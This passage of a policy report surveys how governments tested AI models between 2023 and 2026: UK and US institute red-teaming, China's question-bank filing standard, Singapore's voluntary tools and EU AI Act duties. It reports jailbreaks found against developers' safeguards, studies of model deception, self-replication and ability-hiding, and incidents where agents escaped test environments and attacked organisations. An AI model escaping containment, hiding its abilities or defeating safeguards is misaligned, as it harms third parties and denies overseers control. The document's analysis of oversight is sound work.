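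More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance across models (R² = 0.097). Resistance seems to depend mainly on how much work the developer put into the model's defences. This is useful for policy because a company can improve its safeguards by working harder on them, and cannot assume that its next model will be safer by default.

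Even strong safeguards give defenders only limited time, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its refusals and switch off its filters. If open models reach the abilities of today's closed ones within four to eight months, as outside data in the trends report suggest, defenders have about that long to prepare. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might give them longer. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering worked well for open models of proteins, but that further training could undo it.

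### The early US institute and its joint tests with the UK

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the US institute its first tasks, including developing standards for safe AI. NIST formally established the institute in February 2024, along with a supporting consortium that included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the institute access to new models before and after release. These agreements were also voluntary, since the order's reporting requirement did not oblige developers to let the institute test their models.

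In April 2024 the UK and US institutes agreed to test models together and to share findings, access and staff. They published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 that December. Claude did far better than the comparison models in biology and engineering, but the testers found several ways around its safeguards, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Overall, o1 performed about as well as OpenAI's older GPT-4o, but it had unusual trouble using tools, so the result may understate its abilities.

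Both companies released their models before the institutes published their findings, Anthropic by four weeks and OpenAI by about two. The developers could have used the findings before publication, but customers had no access to them until then.

The institute continued after the executive order ended in January 2025. That June, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission.

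### The international network's joint exercises

The UK and US institutes tested models differently, and Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic complained about the lack of a common standard. The international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, had several countries test the same model to find out how much such differences matter.

For the first exercise, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general knowledge, performance in several languages, and tendency to invent facts when working from a supplied text. Small differences in method changed the scores. For instance, one tester might phrase the instructions differently or run a compressed copy of the model, which uses less memory and makes slightly different errors. Two institutes can therefore publish different scores for nominally the same model without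 either making a mistake.

In early 2025 Singapore's institute led a second exercise, on whether safeguards hold in different languages. Participants tested two open models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, with translated requests about crime, privacy and other harms. Both people and a language model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language, as did the agreement between the automated and human graders. Unreliable automated grading is a serious problem for countries that cannot afford many human graders. If an automated grader grades Telugu answers wrongly, a developer may believe that its model is safe in Telugu without a proper check.

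The third exercise, which AISI reported in July 2025, dealt with agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. The participants were more interested in improving the tests than in ranking the models. This was sensible at that stage, because two laboratories can differ in many more ways when they run an agent test than when they run a list of questions. They must also agree on the tools, the time limit, the number of attempts, and whether an agent passes if it reaches the goal by a forbidden method.

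These exercises matter for any law that would let a developer test once and use the result in several countries. A regulator could accept a foreign score only if it came with the exact model version, code, settings and grading method. Shared software such as Inspect makes this easier, though it cannot determine which settings are right. The institutes were still working on common practice when they met in Seoul in July 2026. By then the group had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also dropping the word "safety".

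### What developers changed

The best-documented effects of government testing are repairs to safeguards. AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In response, OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters, and AISI then attacked the new version. CAISI separately found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that, in certain conditions, could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

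Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that protect its models. After the testers found a universal jailbreak that the classifiers could not detect, the company redesigned its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. Anthropic says this was one of several changes that followed from the testers' work.

The testers had far more help than a criminal would. Between them, the two companies supplied models that did not refuse requests, unreleased safeguards, internal rules, and the scores or reasoning of the systems that detect misuse. OpenAI also stopped its software from banning the testers' accounts. This access helps testers find weaknesses faster, but some of those weaknesses would be very hard for an outsider to discover. By the end of the work with OpenAI, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off many warnings and probably lost their account.

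The companies wrote these accounts themselves, but AISI welcomes them in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and NIST describes the changes as concrete security improvements that resulted from CAISI's work. There is therefore little reason to doubt that the repairs happened. Their effect is less certain, because neither company published success rates for the same attacks before and after the repairs. AISI's automated jailbreaks of February 2026, which worked against the best-defended systems, suggest that the repairs made attacks harder but not impossible.

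There is no comparable public evidence that an AISI test has ever stopped or delayed a release. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, one member claimed that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including ways to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. The member added that Anthropic had released the product anyway, and asked for a statutory power to delay such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models beforehand, but did not address the claim about the release and offered no new powers.

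Even if the claim is right, it does not show that the release was reckless. AISI has broken every system it has tested, so a rule that blocked any model with a known jailbreak would block all of them. A workable rule would have to set a minimum for the skill and time an attack requires, and AISI's measurements of expert effort would be a natural starting point. By the time of the debate, both models were offline worldwide after the US government intervened. AISI can warn a developer but cannot intervene in this way.

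Other harms fall outside the institute's main tests. Measuring a model's skill at hacking or biology does not show whether its developer will let users undress people in photographs. In a House of Commons exchange in 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's work had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images.

AISI's influence on the government is easier to see. The minister told the Lords that, after the tests of Mythos, officials had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on their defences. Giving such advice requires no cooperation from the developer once the test is over, and it may be the most dependable way for a body that cannot block a release to use its tests.

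The institute's position is less secure than its reputation suggests. In July 2026 a new government decided to break up the institute's parent department, and Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, warned that the reorganisation could take twelve months, or "three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. That summer AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). On 12 October it set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need, though these are voluntary.

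## 2023 to 2026: mandatory test sets in China and voluntary testing in Singapore

AISI has no power to stop a release. In China, by contrast, a company must assess a chatbot's safety and file the chatbot with the state before offering it to the public, and since 2024 the assessment has had numerical pass marks. Singapore's government has also built tests for AI, but companies don't have to use them.

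### From the Interim Measures to a national standard

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The Measures require providers to uphold "socialist core values", and Article 17 requires a safety assessment and filing for any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise society. In practice, this vague category covers most public chatbots. The Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

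Article 17 did not specify what the assessment should contain. A national standards committee, TC260, supplied the details in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. CSET's English translation is titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

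The government issued a revised version in April 2025 as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so its practical force comes from the filing procedure it supports. As with the Western safety frameworks, companies helped to write the rules for testing their own products. The drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

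### The question banks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of socialist core values, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and spreading pornography or harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

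The provider builds three banks of questions and tests the model on random samples from each. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of the national standard, gives these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
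| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

People mark one sample of general answers and software marks another, and each sample must score at least 90 per cent. The scores are based on the model's output before any further processing. Users of the finished product will probably see fewer bad answers than the scores suggest, because the provider must also screen what users type.

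The standard also covers the training data. A provider may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96 per cent of 4,000 randomly chosen items must pass a manual check.

Under the 2024 document, the provider may run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the person who checked its legality must all sign the report, which makes it harder for executives to blame a false report on their engineers.

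### A model that passes one set and fails another

Suppose a model answers 930 of 1,000 general questions acceptably, which is 93 per cent and a pass. It also refuses 291 (97 per cent) of the 300 questions it should refuse. But it refuses 24 (8 per cent) of the 300 questions it should answer, which exceeds the limit of 15 (5 per cent). Perhaps it reacts to any mention of the Communist Party.

The developer retrains the model to be less cautious. It now wrongly refuses only 12 questions, but it correctly refuses only 282, below the minimum of 285. It fails again because the standard requires a model to meet every mark.

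The third bank prevents a chatbot from passing the other two by refusing anything sensitive, which would be the easiest way to pass them. The bank must contain at least 20 questions on each listed topic, including China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a general-purpose chatbot has to discuss these subjects.

The 90 per cent pass mark has a statistical weakness because it is an average over all the questions. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on any one political risk, so a model could give a forbidden answer to all 50 and still score 97.5 per cent. A Chinese regulator would hardly accept such a model, but the pass mark alone would not exclude it.

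The other weakness is that the provider draws the sample. If a model wrongly refuses 30 of the 500 questions in the third bank, its true rate is 6 per cent and it should fail. But about 17 per cent of random samples of 300 would include 15 or fewer of those questions, and the model would pass. The 2024 document does not limit the number of samples, so a provider could draw three and have about a 42 per cent chance of at least one pass.

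### Filing

Meeting the published marks is only part of what a company has to do, because officials also test the model themselves. The provider applies to the provincial office of the CAC with its assessment report, test questions, list of blocked keywords and other documents. Officials run their tests before the application goes to the national regulator. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that a CAC team had worked through the test in one company's conference room. The company failed the first time and was not clearly told why, and the whole process took months.

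In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, describe a "dual filing" requirement under which a generative AI product also needs a separate filing for its algorithms. An app that just calls a model already on the register needs only a simpler local registration.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The register had 346 services in March 2025, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By the end of that year it had 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These totals count neither models nor companies, according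 to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The regulator's notices omit applications that failed, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

The regulator acts against products already on the market. The first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that had broken the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. New York's department waited for complaints about hiring software and took no action on this scale.

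### Content before capability

The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern socialist core values or discrimination. No category measures whether a model can break into a computer network or help somebody grow a pathogen, so a dangerous model could pass every part of the test.

Some of the listed risks, such as breaches of privacy, would worry regulators anywhere, but CSET notes that the guidelines on answering questions about Chinese politics and history are specific to China's tightly censored internet. The human rights group HRIC (2026) argues that political requirements are increasingly part of the design of Chinese AI systems. Repeating official Chinese narratives can count in a model's favour in China, but a US government evaluation of DeepSeek treated it as a fault.

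One sentence in the 2024 document covered more extreme dangers. It advised providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI being used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document provided no question bank or pass mark for these dangers, and the 2025 standard does not repeat the advice in its requirements or its list of risks.

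TC260 covered such dangers in a separate series of guidance documents. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, added loss of control over AI to the committee's list of risks, according to China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlights the framework's call for a national AI safety assessment system, but warns that the science of measuring these risks is immature in China and elsewhere. Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, updated the classification of risks and revised the countermeasures, according to Beijing News' *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

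Officials have begun to take dangerous capabilities more seriously. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited Claude Mythos as a sign that AI was making cyberattacks much cheaper and easier. But he listed this second of six risks, after the threat to political security from rumours and faked media (etnet, *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台*, 2026).

The new rules of 2026 have mostly dealt with particular products. *China's new AI rules*, by Zhao, describes three developments in July, on AI ethics, agents and systems that imitate human personalities. That month the authorities also approved a project to write a mandatory national standard for the security of agents, according to ITBear's *智能体安全强制性国家标准立项 筑牢AI产业安全防线新举措* (2026). The standard could eventually require tests of what agents can do, but the approval only starts the drafting.

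No Chinese rule in force by November 2026 appears to require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Zhang Linghan, a law professor listed as a drafter of both test documents, said that frontier regulation does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

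### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

Chinese researchers do run such tests voluntarily. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that had helped to draft TC260-003, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. The framework resembles those of the Western developers. It sets a "yellow line", an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a "red line", a level of danger at which the developer should suspend development or deployment. To judge where a model falls against these lines, assessors consider where it will operate, who might use it to cause harm, and which of its capabilities would make that harm possible.

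The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between agents. It found that no model had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or AI research, but most had crossed it for manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biology and chemistry. Anthropic and OpenAI had faced the same difficulty that summer.

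The results describe models from mid-2025, and the finding on cyberattacks is now out of date. A revised report in February 2026 used more complex cyber scenarios. These tests address the dangers that the filing procedure leaves out, but the CAC does not make filing depend on them, so a Chinese developer could complete its filing for a model that crosses one of the laboratory's red lines.

### Singapore's voluntary tools

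Singapore chose to make testing easier rather than compulsory. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) introduced AI Verify in 2022 and a year later released the software for anyone to use. The toolkit combines technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with a checklist on how a company manages its system. It was designed for older kinds of AI, such as software that sorts loan applications. A company can use it to show customers how a product performs, but the toolkit sets no ethical standards and does not certify that a system is safe.

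Project Moonshot, released in May 2024, does similar work for language models. Users assemble tests from "recipes", each of which combines a set of questions with a scoring method, and they can add their own recipes. The software also automates some red-teaming. A bank could start with a general test for harmful answers and then write questions about its own products, which no national question bank would include.

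In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it had set up, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They paired 17 organisations already using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports. A general test of the underlying model is of limited use for such a tool, because the hospital needs to know whether a summary leaves out a finding that would change a patient's treatment.

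The pilot's report, published that May, offered four main lessons. Testers should begin by identifying the risks of the particular use, which often took more work than the testing itself. They should expect to create test data, because suitable data seldom existed. They should examine an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. For example, a chatbot that searches company documents may give a wrong answer because it retrieved the wrong page, and a test of the answer alone would not locate the fault. If they use language models to grade answers, they should do so with care and check the grades against human judgement.

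These lessons come from a small group of volunteers, who were probably more careful than the average company. The pilot did not try to establish how safe deployed AI is in general, and participants with poor results could keep using their applications unchanged. IMDA made the pilot a permanent programme in July 2025, and participation remained voluntary.

### A pass mark or a better test

China's approach gives providers clear targets. For example, a service that wrongly refuses 16 of 300 test questions fails. The regulator can also keep a service off the market. New York's bias audit, by contrast, had no pass mark, and the Western safety frameworks leave the final judgement to the company. CSET doubts that the Chinese authorities can enforce the standard's stricter provisions in such a competitive industry, but their control over filing gives them more leverage than AISI or IMDA has.

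The drawback is that developers train for the test. The national standard even suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and then testing the model again, as one possible safety measure. It does not require the final assessment to use different questions, so a high score may show only that the model has learned those answers, as with a leaked benchmark. Monthly updates to the banks reduce the problem, and unannounced questions from officials probably reduce it more. But the 31 risk categories and the main pass marks stayed essentially the same between 2024 and 2025, while developers were turning chatbots into agents.

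Singapore's testers can respond to such a change within weeks, and they examine the application that people use. But the companies that most need testing are the least likely to volunteer for it. China can block a product but does not require tests for dangerous capabilities. Singapore could help to develop those tests, but it could not make anyone act on the results. China's gap is probably easier to close, because Article 17 already requires an assessment and the authorities could add capability tests by revising the standard.

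## 2024 to 2026: the European Union makes model evaluation a legal duty

The European Union's approach is nearly the opposite of China's. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must test them for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but do not need permission to release them.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. An amendment in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but did not change those dates. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

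### Models above 10^25 operations

The duty to evaluate applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order, and ten thousand H100 chips would reach it in about 29 days.

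According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the law is meant for the most advanced models at any given time, which only a handful of companies were then making. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops. It can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is harmless, but has the burden of proof.

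### The duties and the powers behind them

Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect their models against theft and attack. Four other articles give the Commission its means of enforcement:

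| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or through independent experts | The information was insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Ask the developer to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For added safeguards, an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
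| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. It does not have to use those powers in the order the articles list them. If the scientific panel issues an alert about a model, the Commission can start an evaluation without first sending a request for information.

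Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may demand unusually deep access to a model, including everything the developer's employees can use, the model's weights and the computers that host it. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which would make it harder for the company to train its next model on the Commission's questions.

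Before August 2026 the Commission relied on AI companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, that May. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times but had not obtained access to Claude Mythos. The UK's AISI, which has no legal powers, had already tested Mythos.

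### The Code of Practice

Few standardised methods existed when the Act became law. Until European standards are ready, developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with comments from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, who must always assess four risks:

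- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model helps with large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: somebody uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

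Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination, the subject of New York's bias audit and of nine categories in China's standard, is not one of the four. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, argued in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that enforcement should not focus only on cyberattacks and loss of control.

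The Code lets developers choose their methods, such as question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations. The tests must measure what they are meant to measure, and other people must be able to reproduce them. Developers must also test whether someone could get around their safeguards.

Developers must try at least as hard to elicit a model's abilities as the relevant attackers would. A developer could hardly justify a limit of 2.5 million tokens, for example, if a plausible attacker could use 100 million. Developers must also give the model the tools its users are likely to have, and reduce the chance that it hides its abilities during a test.

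Evaluators need technical skill and knowledge of the danger they are testing for, which a relevant doctorate or three years of applied work in the field can indicate. They also need enough time and computing power, and access to a version of the model with few safeguards. These requirements are more specific than those in most companies' own frameworks, but terms such as "adequate" are open to dispute.

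The Code requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model as well, with two exceptions. One covers a model at least as safe as another that has already been through the full assessment. To use this exception, the developer has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. A new flagship model would rarely qualify, though a smaller, cheaper one might.

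The other exception applies if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Competent evaluators are scarce, so this exception could excuse many developers. It is hard to see how the Code could have avoided it, because release would otherwise depend on whether a few outside firms had time.

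Signatories also promise to give some outside researchers free access after release and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith. This partly provides the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.

The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, records its criteria in a safety framework, and promises to go ahead with a model only if the model meets them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, but it has signed the Code and so remains committed to a version of that promise in Europe. However, Anthropic writes the criteria itself, and the Code sets no numerical pass marks like China's.

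Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, but no Chinese company. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would hold back innovation, and it accused Europe of taking "the wrong path on AI". Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance by other means.

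### One model from training to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations on 30,000 H100 chips. At the rate assumed above, training would take 48 days and cross the European threshold on the tenth day. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission should hear about the model before or soon after training begins. The company then has four weeks to complete its safety framework.

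During training, the company runs quick automated tests at points it has chosen, perhaps each time the computing power used has doubled. Before release, it does the full assessment. Suppose the model does better than any earlier one on questions about growing viruses. The company cannot claim that the model is no more dangerous than an earlier model, so it hires an outside evaluator, who gets past the safeguards in six hours. The company strengthens them, and the evaluator tries again.

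The company puts the results in a model report for the AI Office. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers the risk acceptable, and states what would make that conclusion invalid. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, so officials can check whether the scores match what the model did. The company must also include the outside evaluator's report or justify not using one.

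A company should give the AI Office the report by the day it releases the model, but if it is acting in good faith, it may send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one. Millions of people could therefore use the model for three weeks before officials see the full argument for its safety. Even when the report is on time, the company does not need approval to release the model. If officials find the report unconvincing, the model will already be on sale when they ask questions, evaluate it and eventually seek its withdrawal.

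After release, the company must update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to developers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of these developers, gives this date. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

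More than 30 companies received them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety, and about twenty got questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

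Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the safety questions covered how companies protect their models, how they let independent evaluators test them, and how they monitor them after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on carrying out external evaluations. Virkkunen called external testing an obligation under the Act, which is a generous reading because Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. The explicit requirement is in the Code, so Meta could argue that good internal testing is enough.

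The companies had replied by November, and the AI Office was studying their answers. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

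The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The companies' reporting had been uneven. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both had told the Commission about the best-known attacks before the public heard of them. But Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not filed a required report about an incident in May. In another case, OpenAI's agents filled a disused German wiki with about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm,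 and that the wiki incident was not clearly either. OpenAI eventually filed a report on it, but the Commission would not disclose when.

The Commission's procedure requires it to formally open proceedings before it can impose a fine, though some news outlets were already calling its work an investigation by October. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. The Commission had announced no evaluation of its own and no fine.

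### Whether the Act covers testing before release

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models when these attacks happened, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers that stage. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes a matching exception in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built on concepts such as "placing on the market", and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

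The Commission has given two answers about when the duties apply, and they do not quite agree. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

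Article 55 gives the broader answer some support, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its use. One way to reconcile this with Article 2(8) is to apply the duties to every model that a company eventually sells, and to let the Commission examine that model's whole history. A company would then have to answer for careless testing of a model it later released. A model that never left the company would remain outside the Act, even if it caused damage.

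The official's version would cover such a model, but it has less support in the text. Article 2(8) says that testing in real-world conditions falls outside the exclusion, so the Commission could argue that an agent attacking real companies was being tested in those conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition. The Commission would also have to establish an effect on the EU market, which may be one reason it asked where the incidents had consequences.

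Bloomberg's sources describe a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument fits the Code better than the Act, because the Code's signatories have promised to assess risks throughout development. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

The Commission's remedies are also weaker before release, because it cannot withdraw or recall a model that is not yet on the market. In urgent cases, its July regulation lets it keep a model off the market temporarily if there is initial evidence of a breach. A company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. A ruling would probably settle the question of scope but could take years.

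### Cost, trade secrets and staff

OpenAI calls for a "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based approach" in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, and Meta believes the Code slows innovation. Running the tests is fairly cheap compared with training a model. At two dollars per chip-hour, a 29-day training run on ten thousand chips would cost about 14 million dollars, and 3,000 *ExploitGym* runs with GPT-5.5 would cost less than 1 per cent of that.

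Specialist staff, laboratory trials and delayed releases cost far more, and a small developer has fewer customers to pay for them. The threshold exempts most small developers, and the Code reduces the work for models no more dangerous than their predecessors. For the largest companies, delay is probably a more serious objection than cost. The Code limits the delay by letting them release a model without waiting for the AI Office's verdict.

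Trade secrets are a harder problem, because an official with access to a model's weights could leak something worth billions. Outside experts working for the Commission must keep information confidential and adequately secure, and the developer can object to an expert who is not independent. But the power to switch off logging makes it harder for the developer to notice a theft. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect models it had access to, its spokesperson gave no details, according to The Decoder.

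The rules on independence may also make experts harder to find. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI developer in the previous twelve months. Many of the most experienced evaluators learned their work by doing it for developers. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission will have to judge in each case how much a past contract matters.

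The AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff. Pour Demain, a Swiss policy group, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

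*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, published by Agence Europe, reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the Commission's safety unit have technical backgrounds. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as lead scientific adviser and invited outside firms to bid for work that includes evaluating AI agents. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

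Concentrating on those companies would help, but the office would still depend heavily on what they tell it. Uuk reports that in November, Pour Demain and other groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and evaluation results. The AI Office could begin checking evaluation results by using its Article 92 powers to repeat a few of the tests in one model report. The Commission has asked for 38 more enforcement staff, and whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

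## 2024 to 2026: what benchmarks and evaluations fail to measure

Many of the best-known tests of language models are less valid than the European Union's Code of Practice requires. A developer can therefore run every required test and still not know whether its model is dangerous.

### Scores for loosely defined abilities

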